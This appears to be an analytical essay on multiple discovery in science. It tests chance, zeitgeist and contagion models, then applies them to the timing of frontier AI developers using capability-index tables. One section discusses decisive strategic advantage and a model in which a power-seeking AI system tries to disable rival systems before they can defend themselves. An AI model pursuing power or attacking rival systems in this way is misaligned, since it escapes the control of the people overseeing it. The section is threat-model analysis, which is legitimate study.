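But if fast news keeps grades low, low grades don't show that discoveries are hard to make. In the window model that fits Simonton's list, an average of 0.53 further people make the discovery before the news arrives. If news traveled twice as fast and nothing else changed, triplets would become half as common relative to doublets. A historian who applied Price's formula to those two grades would conclude that the share of unmade discoveries had risen from 45% to 67%, even though the model has no unmade discoveries in either case.

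Simonton also argues that a deterministic process should produce more high-grade multiples than low-grade ones. That holds only if researchers work in isolation, but his own explanation of simultaneity assumes that they stop when they hear that someone else has made the discovery.

### Who ripened the apples?

The conclusion is about a share of *possible* discoveries, which nobody has ever listed. In Price's model they are apples on a tree, all ripe when the picking starts. The lower bound for mixed Poisson distributions gives a minimum number of discoveries that remain unmade, but doesn't identify them. They might include a missing theory of heredity, or they might all be minor lemmas.

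Ripeness matters even more, because the zeitgeist reading is mainly about it. Kroeber compared one generation with another, whereas Price's model compares pickers within a single season and assumes the fruit is already ripe.

Around 2003, mathematicians produced three independent proofs that structures called Moufang loops obey a rule long known for groups. According to *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, all three depended on a 70-page classification theorem that Peter Kleidman had published in 1987. For proofs that use this theorem, μ was zero before 1987, however many people tried. The theorem explains why the proofs became possible, which supports the zeitgeist reading. It doesn't explain why nobody finished for 16 years, or why three proofs then came at about the same time.

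Simonton accepts much of this. In his 2018 account, the zeitgeist affects the creative process at its start and end. Each person learns a different sample of the field's accumulated ideas and combines ideas by trial and error, without knowing which combinations will work. Other members of the field then decide which results to accept. Simonton also accepts Kroeber's later evidence that great scientists and artists cluster in golden ages. Kroeber found no notable scientist in Islamic civilization between 700 and 750, but at least two dozen for each half-century between 950 and 1050. Simonton's doctoral research found that civilizations were more creative when divided into many independent states.

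This implies that μ depends heavily on time and place. A single μ for several centuries of discoveries is an average over periods when μ was high and periods when it was low, but a claim that discoveries are inevitable "when the time is right" concerns only the high periods.

### Chance as the baseline

In *Creativity in Science*, Simonton ranks chance as the primary cause, while logic, genius and zeitgeist "enhance, or constrain" a process of random combination. He goes further in one chapter, where he invokes Ockham's razor and finds the other three explanations "mostly superfluous".

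In 2009 he offered a more careful defense. He argued that models of random combination, even if incomplete, should be the baseline for judging every other theory. He compared this to significance testing, where a researcher has to show that an effect is larger than chance would produce. On this view, someone who believes in genius or the zeitgeist must find a pattern in the record that chance alone can't explain.

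This is a reasonable rule for deciding what needs an explanation. It would stop Kroeber from treating every striking coincidence as a sign of historical necessity. But failing to reject the baseline doesn't prove it true, especially when the data are weak, and the historical lists are far too short to distinguish Price's model from the window model. Merton's list does clearly depart from the simple Poisson baseline, so by Simonton's own rule something in it needs explaining.

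Parsimony doesn't give much reason to prefer Price's model either, because the window model is just as simple. The window model is also a chance model, in which someone always makes the discovery and luck decides who makes it first. Merton could therefore accept chance as the baseline for who makes a discovery and how many others make it too, and still hold that the discovery was inevitable.

### What counts as the same discovery

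The premise that μ is near 1 depends on the compilers' judgment that two people discovered the same thing. Critics have long doubted such judgments. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained in 1966 that lists of multiple discoveries group different inventions under one generic name. In 1978 the historian Edward Constant examined steam turbines and Pelton water wheels, two standard examples from engineering. The economist Don Patinkin proposed in 1983 that a person should count as a discoverer only if the discovery was the central message of that person's work, not a passing remark that looks important in hindsight.

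Simonton agrees with the critics. He says that steam turbines had such different designs that calling them a multiple is meaningless, and that Newton's calculus was so much clumsier than Leibniz's that it held back English mathematics for more than a century. He accepts the Pelton wheel, which F. G. Hesse also invented, as a real doublet. He also removes people who didn't make a discovery independently. Antoine Lavoisier sometimes appears as a third discoverer of oxygen, but Scheele had written to him about it and Priestley had told him in person.

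The discoveries credited to the most people seem to be the most broadly defined. Ogburn and Thomas, whom The Technium quotes, counted at least six inventors of the thermometer. They also wrote that four people independently formulated the conservation of energy in 1847, after Robert Mayer had anticipated them in 1842. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn studied the same episode and saw the rapid, disorderly appearance of the pieces from which others soon built the theory, rather than a true simultaneous discovery. Sunspots are a more convincing quadruplet, because Galileo and his three rivals in 1611 were all observing the same object.

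Whether loose matching inflates μ depends on which grades it affects. Suppose a third of Merton's triplets are really doublets with one wrong name, and the rest of his list is correct. With the corrected counts of 196 doublets and 34 triplets, the estimate of μ from those two grades falls from 0.85 to 0.52, and the implied share of unmade discoveries rises from 43% to 59%. But if a third of the entries at every grade have one name too many, the corrected estimate is 0.87, almost unchanged, because many of the doublets also become singletons and leave the list. Loose matching therefore inflates μ if it is worse at high grades, as the thermometer example suggests. In that case, stricter matching would have raised Simonton's estimate of the share of unmade discoveries even further.

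The meaning of inevitability, however, depends on how strictly discoveries are matched. If a steam turbine has four possible designs, each with a μ of 0.75, any given design has a 47% chance of never being invented, but the chance that nobody invents *any* of them is only e^(−3), or 5%. Some kind of steam turbine is then close to inevitable, even though each design has only about an even chance of being invented. Simonton points out that two people working from different samples of ideas will almost never produce identical combinations. At that level of detail every invention is a singleton, but people who think the steam turbine was inevitable don't mean Charles Parsons's exact arrangement of blades.

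Simonton says that physics would look very different today if Newton or Einstein had died in infancy. He may be right about the notation, the order of results and the style of the theories, but his evidence doesn't show that physics would lack a theory of gravity.

No definition of "the same" will satisfy everybody. Bikard, a management researcher, built a database of 10,927 pairs of papers that later authors often cite side by side. He explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* that the database scores each pair on how often later papers cite both, how similar the texts are, how many months separate them and whether a journal printed them back to back. Users can set their own threshold for what counts as the same. An estimate of μ from any list of multiples should state the threshold used.

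### Counting singletons as well

Surveys of working scientists and some research databases include singletons, which the historical lists leave out. Clancy has collected several of these sources, and they show far less duplication than the lists imply.

In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. He asked whether anyone had ever anticipated, or "scooped", their work. Of those who replied, 63% said this had happened at least once, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that people were halfway through their projects on average, and doubles the 1.2% to get a rate of about 2.5% per project.

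That rate may be too low, because the question about current projects misses any that a scientist dropped after a rival published. The career figure also suggests a higher rate. For 63% of respondents to have been scooped, the rate would have to be about 5% per project if each had finished 20 projects with equal risk, or 2.5% if each had finished about 40.

Hill and Stein have better data, from structural biology between 1999 and 2017. Researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their models in the Protein Data Bank, usually in confidence until they publish. The deposits therefore show when two teams were working on the same protein, even if one published first. Hill and Stein found multiple independent discoveries for 2.9% of proteins. Painter and colleagues studied 3,488 new technical words in evolutionary medicine and found that 197 of them, or 5.6%, were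 introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this is an overestimate, because the same author may have written several of the papers that introduced a word.

In Price's model, among the discoveries that somebody makes, the share with two or more discoverers is 1 − μ / (e^μ − 1). The next table uses this formula to find the μ that each rate implies.

| Source of the rate | Share that are multiples | Implied μ | Implied nullton share |
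|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom's survey, with Clancy's doubling | 2.5% | 0.05 | 95% |
| Hill and Stein's proteins | 2.9% | 0.06 | 94% |
| Painter's keywords | 5.6% | 0.11 | 89% |
| Price's model with μ = 1 | 42% | 1 | 37% |

The rate is even lower for patents. Until 2013, the US patent office had to decide who had invented something first when two applicants claimed the same invention. Clancy compares the 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014 with 6.3 million successful applications and gets a rate of about 0.02%.

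Taken literally, the figure for proteins would make Simonton's case much stronger than he made it, since biologists would be missing 94% of the structures they could have solved. But the window model gives the same 2.9% with no failures, if an average of 0.03 further teams finish before news of the first solution reaches them. Biologists could in principle settle this, because they have catalogues of known proteins and can count those that nobody has solved.

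Part of the gap between 42% and 2.9% comes from different rules about time. The surveys mostly count duplicates that overlap, while the historical lists include rediscoveries decades later. Simonton cites a study in which only a fifth of multiples had all their discoverers within one year, and more than a third took a decade or longer. If μ = 1, that fifth would amount to about 8% of all discoveries. This is still nearly three times the rate for proteins, but historians' preference for famous cases could easily explain a gap of that size.

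### Ideas that people expect to matter

A list of multiples would favor discoveries that attracted many searchers even if historians had no preference for famous ones. In Price's model, a possible discovery with a μ of 1 is more than 200 times as likely to have two or more discoverers as one with a μ of 0.05. Historians add a second bias by writing mainly about discoveries that turned out to be important.

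Clancy reports good evidence that important ideas attract more duplication. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only facts available before anyone started work, such as the number of earlier papers on the protein and whether it occurs in humans. More teams worked on the proteins with higher predictions. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Predicted citations are more convincing evidence than actual citations, because a discovery might become famous partly through a race to make it. Actual citations show the same pattern, since papers on duplicated proteins received 26 citations in five years and the others received 17.

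The other evidence is weaker but consistent. In Hagstrom's survey, more-cited scientists were more likely to report having been scooped, even after allowing for how many papers they had written. Valuable patents also lead the patent office to reject more later applications than minor patents do, though some of those applicants may have been copying. And when everybody can see that a problem matters, many teams can end up working on it. Bikard counted more than 150 looking for a Covid-19 vaccine.

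Clancy estimates how likely a discovery is to remain unpublished if its first discoverer gives up. If somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing an ordinary idea each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54% and 67%, which corresponds to a μ of 0.4 to 0.6. For a promising idea with an annual chance of 10%, the chance that nobody publishes it falls to 12%, which corresponds to a μ of about 2.1. Clancy assumed the 10% rather than measuring it. The calculation also treats the annual chance as constant, which is a strong assumption because new tools can suddenly make a problem easy.

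So the lists probably overstate μ for a typical discovery and may be roughly right for a famous one. This weakens the general claim that discoveries are inevitable, but not the narrower claim that *major* discoveries are, as long as people see their importance in advance. Clancy expects the least redundancy among ideas that look minor beforehand and turn out to matter. Mendel's work on peas may be an example.

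### When news cannot get through

One way to test Merton's idea of forestalled multiples is to find researchers who couldn't hear about each other's results and see whether they made the same discoveries.

If two equally large communities worked in complete isolation for a generation, the overlap between their discoveries would distinguish the readings quite well. If discoveries are inevitable within that time, each community should repeat nearly everything the other discovers. If all discoveries are equally easy and the combined μ is 1, μ is 0.5 for each community, and each should repeat 39% of the other's discoveries. If the combined μ is 0.06, each should repeat about 3%.

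The First World War came close to creating such a separation. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. They also compared the titles of papers across countries. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to the closest papers from the Central Powers as to the closest papers from the United States. During the war, American papers grew steadily less similar to those from the Central Powers. The divergence stopped after the war, but the two sides didn't fully converge again.

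This counts against the expectation that isolated scientists will make the same discoveries in parallel. But four years is a short time, governments had put many scientists to work on the war, and similar titles are a crude sign of similar discoveries. Separation also removes the announcements that forestall a second discoverer, but it stops the two sides from sharing the knowledge and problems that would lead them to the same discoveries. A defender of the zeitgeist reading can reply that two cultures should be expected to make different discoveries. The evidence counts more strongly against Sapir's suggestion that the fixed structure of the world keeps research on the same paths.

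The isolation during the Cold War lasted longer. Borjas and Doran describe how the probability theorist Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow from the 1930s, and how his student Vladimir Arnold started the field of symplectic topology. American mathematicians did much less in these areas than the size of their community would suggest. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When he asked a Soviet mathematician, he learned that the Soviets had already done a lot of work on such problems. American citations to Soviet papers rose sharply once the isolation ended.

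There are also good cases for inevitability. In 1971 Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently found roughly equivalent versions of the theorem that founded the theory of NP-completeness. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson proved a basic theorem about flows through networks in a 1954 report for the RAND Corporation, and Anton Kotzig proved a restricted version in his 1956 thesis in Bratislava. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* describes an even more remarkable pair from two barely connected cultures. What are now called the Bernoulli numbers appeared in posthumous books by Takakazu Seki, published in Japan in 1712, and Jacob Bernoulli, published in Switzerland in 1713.

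Anecdotes can't measure the overlap, because people remember the surprising matches and gaps. The aggregate evidence is also ambiguous. Borjas and Doran found large effects on American mathematicians' careers when Soviet mathematicians arrived, but the total number of papers and the citations to them changed little. Clancy suggests this may be because the most important ideas had crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or because Americans had discovered them independently.

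Patents provide a smaller test. The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, which could take years. It then began publishing most applications after 18 months. Lück and colleagues found that this change led to 5% to 15% fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones. Earlier publication therefore prevented some duplication, but most of the overlap remained. That overlap is weak evidence against Merton, since many inventors may never have looked at the published applications.

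Clancy suggests a direct test, which is to take the 100 most cited Soviet mathematics papers that didn't reach the West and count how many have an American counterpart. A fuller version could also estimate the number of nulltons with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose Soviet mathematicians made 100 discoveries in some field and Americans made 80, including 40 that the Soviets also made. The Americans made 40% of the Soviet discoveries. If they also made 40% of all possible discoveries, there were 200 in total, of which the two sides made 140 and missed 60. If some discoveries were easier than others, both sides would tend to make the easy ones, and the true number missed would be higher than 60.

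## What each reading predicts for the number of AI developers

Forestalling matters much less for companies that build AI than it does for the historical lists. A company that learns a rival has built a better model usually keeps working on its own, because it can't sell the rival's. Research papers are therefore a poor guide to companies. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* found only four pairs on the same topic among 162 candidates for simultaneous discovery, but forestalling may have kept that number low.

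If most developers keep trying, most of them may reach a capability eventually. The readings differ over how many arrive soon after the first.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) use the idea of multiple discovery to argue that the full automation of work is inevitable. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* uses it to assess how much particular decisions affect the spread of AI models. Neither work derives a number of developers, so the calculations below are new.

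The predictions assume six developers, a number chosen for convenience rather than taken from a count. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about seven models a year are trained with at least a third as much computing power as the largest model, and about 15 with at least a tenth. One developer can release several of those models, and the estimates have wide ranges.

### Six independent searches

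For the chance reading, suppose that each developer has the same chance of success every week, with a mean wait of 12 months. The first of the six will succeed after two months on average. The other five will each still have a mean wait of 12 months, because past effort doesn't bring success any closer in this model.

Each of them has a 1 − e^(−3/12), or 22.1%, chance of succeeding within the next three months. With so few developers, the number of others that succeed in that time follows the binomial distribution.

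There is no other developer in 29% of cases, one in 41%, and two or more in 31% (rounding makes the total 101%). The chance of no other developer would be 33% under a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

These figures depend heavily on the number of developers. If each of n developers has a mean wait of T months, the chance that no other developer arrives within w months of the first is e^(−(n − 1)w/T). For a mean wait of 12 months and a three-month window, that chance is 61% with three developers and 8% with eleven.

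On average, the second of six developers arrives 2.4 months after the first, and the last about 27 months after. So the chance reading predicts that the leader will often have a close rival, while some developers will take years to follow.

The constant weekly chance is the least realistic assumption. Developers have to buy chips, collect data and train a model, so a developer that has worked for a year is probably closer to success than one that has just started. This makes arrival times more regular than a constant chance would.

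### A common date

On the zeitgeist reading, AI developers are all waiting for the same prerequisites. Barnett and colleagues argue that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites are in place. Their example is the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran independently in March and April 1937. In AI, the obvious shared prerequisite is compute.

A shared input can produce nearly simultaneous results. In a more recent case, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, a graduate student and a pair of cryptographers used the same AI model in different ways on one problem and submitted their papers three hours apart.

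Suppose the six developers' dates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around a common date, with a standard deviation of one month. The first and last are then about 2.5 months apart on average. All five of the others arrive within three months of the first in 72% of cases, and none of them does in about one case in a thousand.

A scatter of one month is hard to justify from compute alone. If the leading developer's training compute grows tenfold every two years, a rival with a third as much compute is about a year behind. A rival one month behind has about 91% of the leader's compute. The models that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* places near the frontier could therefore be many months apart.

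Developers also have to decide to spend the money. Ben Cottier estimates in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than the field would have expected, with a 90% range of 5 to 17 months. He thinks this was most likely because OpenAI was willing to pay for more compute than its rivals were. Barnett and colleagues say that enough compute to train a model at the level of GPT-4 became available around 2020, "just two years" before OpenAI trained it. Two years is short by historical standards but very long compared with the leads at issue here.

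With a larger scatter, the zeitgeist reading is harder to tell from the chance reading. If the standard deviation is 3.8 months, the average gap between the first two developers is 2.4 months, the same as in the chance model. The two readings can then be told apart only by the later arrivals, since the last developer is about 10 months behind the first, compared with 27 in the chance model.

Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects the claim that technology is wholly predetermined and argues that people can choose to advance some technologies ahead of others. If six companies reached one capability at the same time, that wouldn't refute his argument, because they could all have chosen the same goal.

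### Followers who learn from the leader

Developers may also reach a capability at about the same time because the first one helps the rest. *Model capabilities and four minute mile* compares AI with running, where Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in 1954 and five more runners did it within two years. The essay also mentions shared ideas and similar access to money and compute, which belong to the zeitgeist reading, so it combines both explanations.

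News that a capability exists can persuade a rival to pay for an expensive attempt to develop it. Employees who change companies take knowledge with them, and a developer can train its own model on the outputs of a rival's model. These are all forms of positive contagion. The followers have the capability, but they did not discover it independently.

Suppose the first arrival triples everyone else's rate of success, cutting their mean wait from 12 months to 4. The table compares the three models.

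| Others within three months of the first | Chance (mean wait 12 months) | Common date (scatter 1 month) | Contagion (mean wait falls to 4 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 1 | 41% | 0.5% | 13% |
| 2 | 23% | 2% | 29% |
| 3 | 7% | 6% | 33% |
| 4 | 1% | 20% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 72% | 4% |

Six independent developers who each had a mean wait of four months from the start would produce exactly the same numbers as the contagion column. The count after the first arrival therefore can't establish contagion, just as the historical grades couldn't. The wait *before* the first arrival would help tell the two apart, since it averages two months with contagion and about 20 days without it, but there is rarely a clear date on which everyone began.

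Contagion also takes time. If a model takes six months from decision to finished training, a rival that starts only when it hears that the first model is finished can't finish its own within three months. We would then see one developer, or a few that got there independently, followed by a second wave.

Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up work on scaling language models at Google and DeepMind (then separate laboratories) by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. He couldn't tell whether the cause was insider knowledge, the published paper or the excitement afterwards. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told him that DeepMind began scaling up soon after his move, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". It would be misleading to call DeepMind's model either fully independent or a copy.

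*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) used the scores of successive models to test whether developers respond to rivals. After accounting for how good a developer's previous model was, it found that a stronger rival didn't predict a stronger new model (estimated effect −0.078, standard error 0.116). Developers did improve most in the areas where they lagged, which on its own might suggest that they were learning from whoever was ahead.

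This counts against a large effect, but a modest one is still possible, because the 95% range runs from about −0.31 to 0.15. The analysis also removes whatever all developers have in common in a given quarter, so if news of a breakthrough raised everyone's scores at once, the estimate would not include that effect.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Counts for several capabilities are more useful than a count for one. Over ten capabilities, the chance model predicts about 11 other arrivals within three months of the first, the contagion model 26, and the common-date model 46. The chance model also predicts wide variation, with no rival in that period for about three of the ten capabilities and at least two rivals for another three. The common-date model, with a scatter of one month, predicts four or five rivals for nearly every capability. The contagion model predicts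 a high count when the leader reveals a lot and a low count when it keeps the capability secret.

However, a single large model may be the first to pass benchmarks for ten capabilities on the same day, and those results should not count as ten separate pieces of evidence about how developers search.

Changes of leader also help distinguish the readings. If six equal developers search at random, the same one will lead twice in a row one time in six, and three times in a row one time in 36. If compute fixes each developer's date, the developer with the most compute should keep leading until another gets more. But a changing leader doesn't rule out a common date, because small accidents could decide who comes first within a tight group. A long run of firsts doesn't prove that compute is decisive either, since the leader might have better researchers.

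Lags are a more direct test of the compute explanation. If the leader's compute grows tenfold every two years, a developer with half as much should be about seven months behind, and one with a quarter as much about 14 months behind. Under the chance reading, lags would vary a lot even between developers with equal compute. Under contagion, they would depend on when each follower learned of the result.

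The most useful evidence would be a record of what followers knew and when they started. A developer that began its final training run before it heard of a rival's success can reasonably be counted as independent, at least for the decisions it had already made. The date of the public announcement can't settle this, because rivals may learn of the work earlier. Cottier notes that a press article seems to have referred to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or to early work on it, 11 months before OpenAI announced it. Rivals may hear even more through friends and former colleagues.

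Release dates have a similar problem. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports speculation that American laboratories keep trained models in reserve to answer competitors, but says no public evidence confirms it. If laboratories do this, release dates could cluster even when the developers reached the capability months apart.

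### When a head start is decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for technological and other advantages great enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether one AI developer could gain such an advantage depends partly on how many others are close behind.

Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish had independently developed irrigation, currency and the concept of zero by 1519, which they take as evidence that technology follows a fixed course. A reader commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) used their encounter as an example of decisive advantage, because a few hundred Spaniards conquered an empire. Others objected that disease and local allies were responsible for much of the victory. Even so, two societies can develop many of the same technologies while one is far enough ahead to defeat the other,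 so convergence doesn't rule out a decisive lead.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, turn the question into an inequality. They imagine AI systems that seek power, the first of which tries to disable the next before it can protect itself. The first system wins if

attack time < lag + defense time

Suppose the second system arrives one month after the first and needs two weeks to prepare a defense. The first then wins if its attack takes less than about six weeks. In general, the first system wins if the lag is longer than the attack time minus the defense time. The next table applies this condition to the lag between the first two of six developers, using the same three models as before.

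| Attack time minus defense time | Chance | Common date | Contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 66% | 21% | 29% |
| 3 months | 29% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 6 months | 8% | almost 0% | 0.1% |

In the chance model, the average gap between the first two developers falls from six months when there are three developers to 1.2 months when there are eleven. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that a leader facing several rivals has to divide its resources and defeat all of them.

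The number of developers matters only if attacking takes longer than defending, because otherwise the first system wins this contest however short the lag is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively take seriously the possibility that defending takes longer, because attackers seem to have the advantage in cybersecurity when both sides invest little, though heavier investment may favor defenders. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues instead that rivals can usually build enough power to resist faster than a leader can build enough to dominate. Which view is right may matter more than the exact number of developers.

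The faster AI progresses after the first arrival, the more a given lag matters. If a system's capability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader 19% more capable than its nearest rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader eight times as capable. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing laboratories get through the takeoff period, when AI advances very rapidly, in 18 months. A common rule would lengthen this to 69 months. Three months is a sixth of the takeoff period without the rule and a twenty-third with it.

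In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the length of the takeoff doesn't affect the result, because they assume it is the same for both systems. But faster progress can still help the leader by making attacks quicker to prepare. In one of their examples, the lag between the systems is probably months, while attack and defense take days, and the chance that a single system ends up in control is at least 92%.

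In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough for such an advantage even if progress were gradual, provided AI made technology advance 10 to 100 times faster. He was answering people who expected many projects to stay close together by trading and stealing technology. His argument fails if ideas also leak ten times faster, because the lead would then shrink as its value grew. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed".

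It therefore matters whether only the leader benefits from the faster progress. If the new capability speeds up AI research and the leader keeps it private, rivals continue at their old speed. If the leader sells access, rivals can use the capability to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds in its model that the longer a company waits to make a capability public, the larger the lead it can build before others can respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects racing to encourage secrecy, which would weaken contagion when the leader's advantage was growing fastest.

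Followers that rely on the leader's results may also be further behind than their lag suggests. In one version of the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower is six months behind and gets 61% of its progress from diffusion, the spread of the leader's advances. If the leader pauses at the start of the takeoff period, the follower needs 9.1 months to catch up, presumably because there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

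A developer may also have a capability without being able to use it on a large scale. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Such a developer would count as an arrival in all three models, but it might be unable to attack a rival or defend itself.

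## How many AI developers have reached capabilities together

Comparing the record with the three models requires capabilities with a fixed threshold and the date each developer reached it. Picking well-known capabilities would repeat the bias in the historical lists, because people pay more attention to a capability when several companies reach it at once. Choosing the thresholds by a rule is safer.

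The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research institute Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. For every fifth point from 135 to 160, the next table shows how many days after the first developer the others reached that score. The counts are new calculations from Epoch AI's list of scores and release dates, which runs to August 2026.

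| Score | First developer | Others within three months | Others in the next three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | OpenAI, 12 September 2024 | Google (90 days) | DeepSeek (130), Anthropic (165) |
| 140 | OpenAI, 17 December 2024 | Anthropic (69) | Google (104), DeepSeek (162) |
| 145 | OpenAI, 16 April 2025 | Google (50), xAI (84) | Anthropic (166) |
| 150 | OpenAI, 7 August 2025 | none | Google (103), Anthropic (182) |
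| 155 | OpenAI, 11 December 2025 | none | Anthropic (126) |
| 160 | OpenAI, 23 April 2026 | Anthropic (47) | list ends too early |

OpenAI came first every time. Usually one rival or none followed within three months.

The models that passed 135 were o1-preview and o1-mini, the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Google passed 135 with an ordinary model, one day before the three-month window closed. If the threshold is instead a reasoning model at least as good as o1-preview (135.77), no other developer reached it within three months. DeepSeek reached it after 130 days, Google after 131 and Anthropic after 165. We would expect this cluster of later releases if rivals started work after seeing o1-preview and needed a few months to finish. But they may have started earlier, and Epoch AI's list includes only models that it could score, so it may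 leave out weaker previews.

Small changes in the scores can greatly change when each developer appears to have passed a threshold. An earlier edition of the index, which Epoch AI used to study changes of lead, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 154.72 instead of the later edition's 155.07. In the earlier edition, OpenAI and Anthropic both passed 155 with models released on 5 February 2026, and Google followed two weeks later. In the later edition, OpenAI was alone above 155 for four months, and Google was still not above 155 in early August. None of the scores involved differs by more than a point between the editions, and their confidence intervals are several points wide.

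### The three models against the record

The next table compares the six scores with the earlier predictions for six developers. It also includes the wider-scatter version of the common-date model.

| | Record | Chance | Common date (scatter 1 month) | Common date (scatter 3.8 months) | Contagion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other arrivals within three months, all six scores | 5 | 7 | 28 | 8 | 16 |
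| Scores with no other arrival within three months | 2 | 1.7 | almost 0 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Average gap between the first two developers | 2.7 months | 2.4 months | 0.6 months | 2.4 months | 0.8 months |

The model in which developers reach a capability around a common date, with a scatter of one month, is clearly wrong. So is the contagion model in which everyone's rate of success triples as soon as the first developer succeeds. Using the earlier edition's scores for the 155 row would raise the total from five to seven, but both models would still be clearly wrong.

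The chance model fits the counts well, but its fit depends on two arbitrary choices, the mean wait of 12 months and the number of developers. With a mean wait of six months, the model would predict 12 other arrivals. A model in which developers' arrivals are scattered widely around a common date fits about as well, so we can't tell from these counts which of the two is right.

The later arrivals are more useful. Four of the scores (135 to 150) have a full year of data after the first developer reached them, and other developers reached them 32 times in total within that year. The table sorts these 32 arrivals by quarter and scales each model to the same total. The common-date row assumes a scatter of five months around a date seven and a half months after the first arrival. Those numbers were chosen to fit the data, so the row shows only that such a model can fit.

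| Months after the first developer | 0–3 | 3–6 | 6–9 | 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 4 | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| Chance (mean wait 12 months) | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Contagion (mean wait falls to 4 months) | 18 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Common date (scatter 5 months) | 5 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

If every developer has a constant weekly chance of success, arrivals should be most frequent right after the first one and then become less frequent, because fewer developers are still trying. In the record they instead become more frequent, with about two-thirds coming in the second half of the year. For the score of 150, no other developer reached it in the first three months, but nine did within the year: Google, Anthropic, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek.

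The chance of success probably isn't constant here, and developers seem to get closer to success as they work. This fits a zeitgeist in which all developers follow the same path but are at different points along it, and it fits slow contagion equally well, since contagion would also bring a second wave in the third quarter.

The 32 arrivals are not independent, though, because the same companies recur at every score. Meta passed 140, 145 and 150 at once when it released Muse Spark in April 2026.

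### The company in front

If six equal developers searched at random, the same one would come first at all six scores about once in 7,776 tries. This is the clearest failure of the chance model with equal developers, but it doesn't rule out luck altogether. A developer that was lucky once may keep its lead for a while, which the model doesn't allow for.

Turnover at the top of the index looks much faster. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from February 2024 to June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads was o1's, at 98 days.

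A new leading model often comes from the company that already led, so the seven-week figure is not the lead that one company has over the next. In the later edition of the index, OpenAI made 12 of the 17 models, Anthropic three and Google two. The lead passed from one company to another nine times, and OpenAI held it for about four-fifths of the period. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of lead, and notes that requiring statistical significance would lengthen several of the leads.

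OpenAI's long run didn't last on every measure. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had replaced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Compute alone doesn't determine which developer reaches a score first, although unequal resources are the obvious explanation for a long run of firsts. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute and came out a month earlier, but scored three points lower. Both estimates are labelled speculative, so the ratio could be far off. OpenAI also releases more models than its rivals, which gives it more chances to reach any given score first.

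Companies with much less compute are a better test. In the year before April 2026, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If compute alone determined the dates, and the leader's compute grew tenfold every two years, Z.ai should have been about two years behind. It passed 150 only eight months after OpenAI and two months after Anthropic. Total spending includes experiments and serving customers as well as the compute behind any one model, but that is unlikely to account for so large a gap, so Z.ai must have had some other advantage. Epoch AI considers whether two forms of contagion, hiring talent and *distillation* (training on a stronger model's outputs), might help such companies keep up.

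### Release dates and what followers knew

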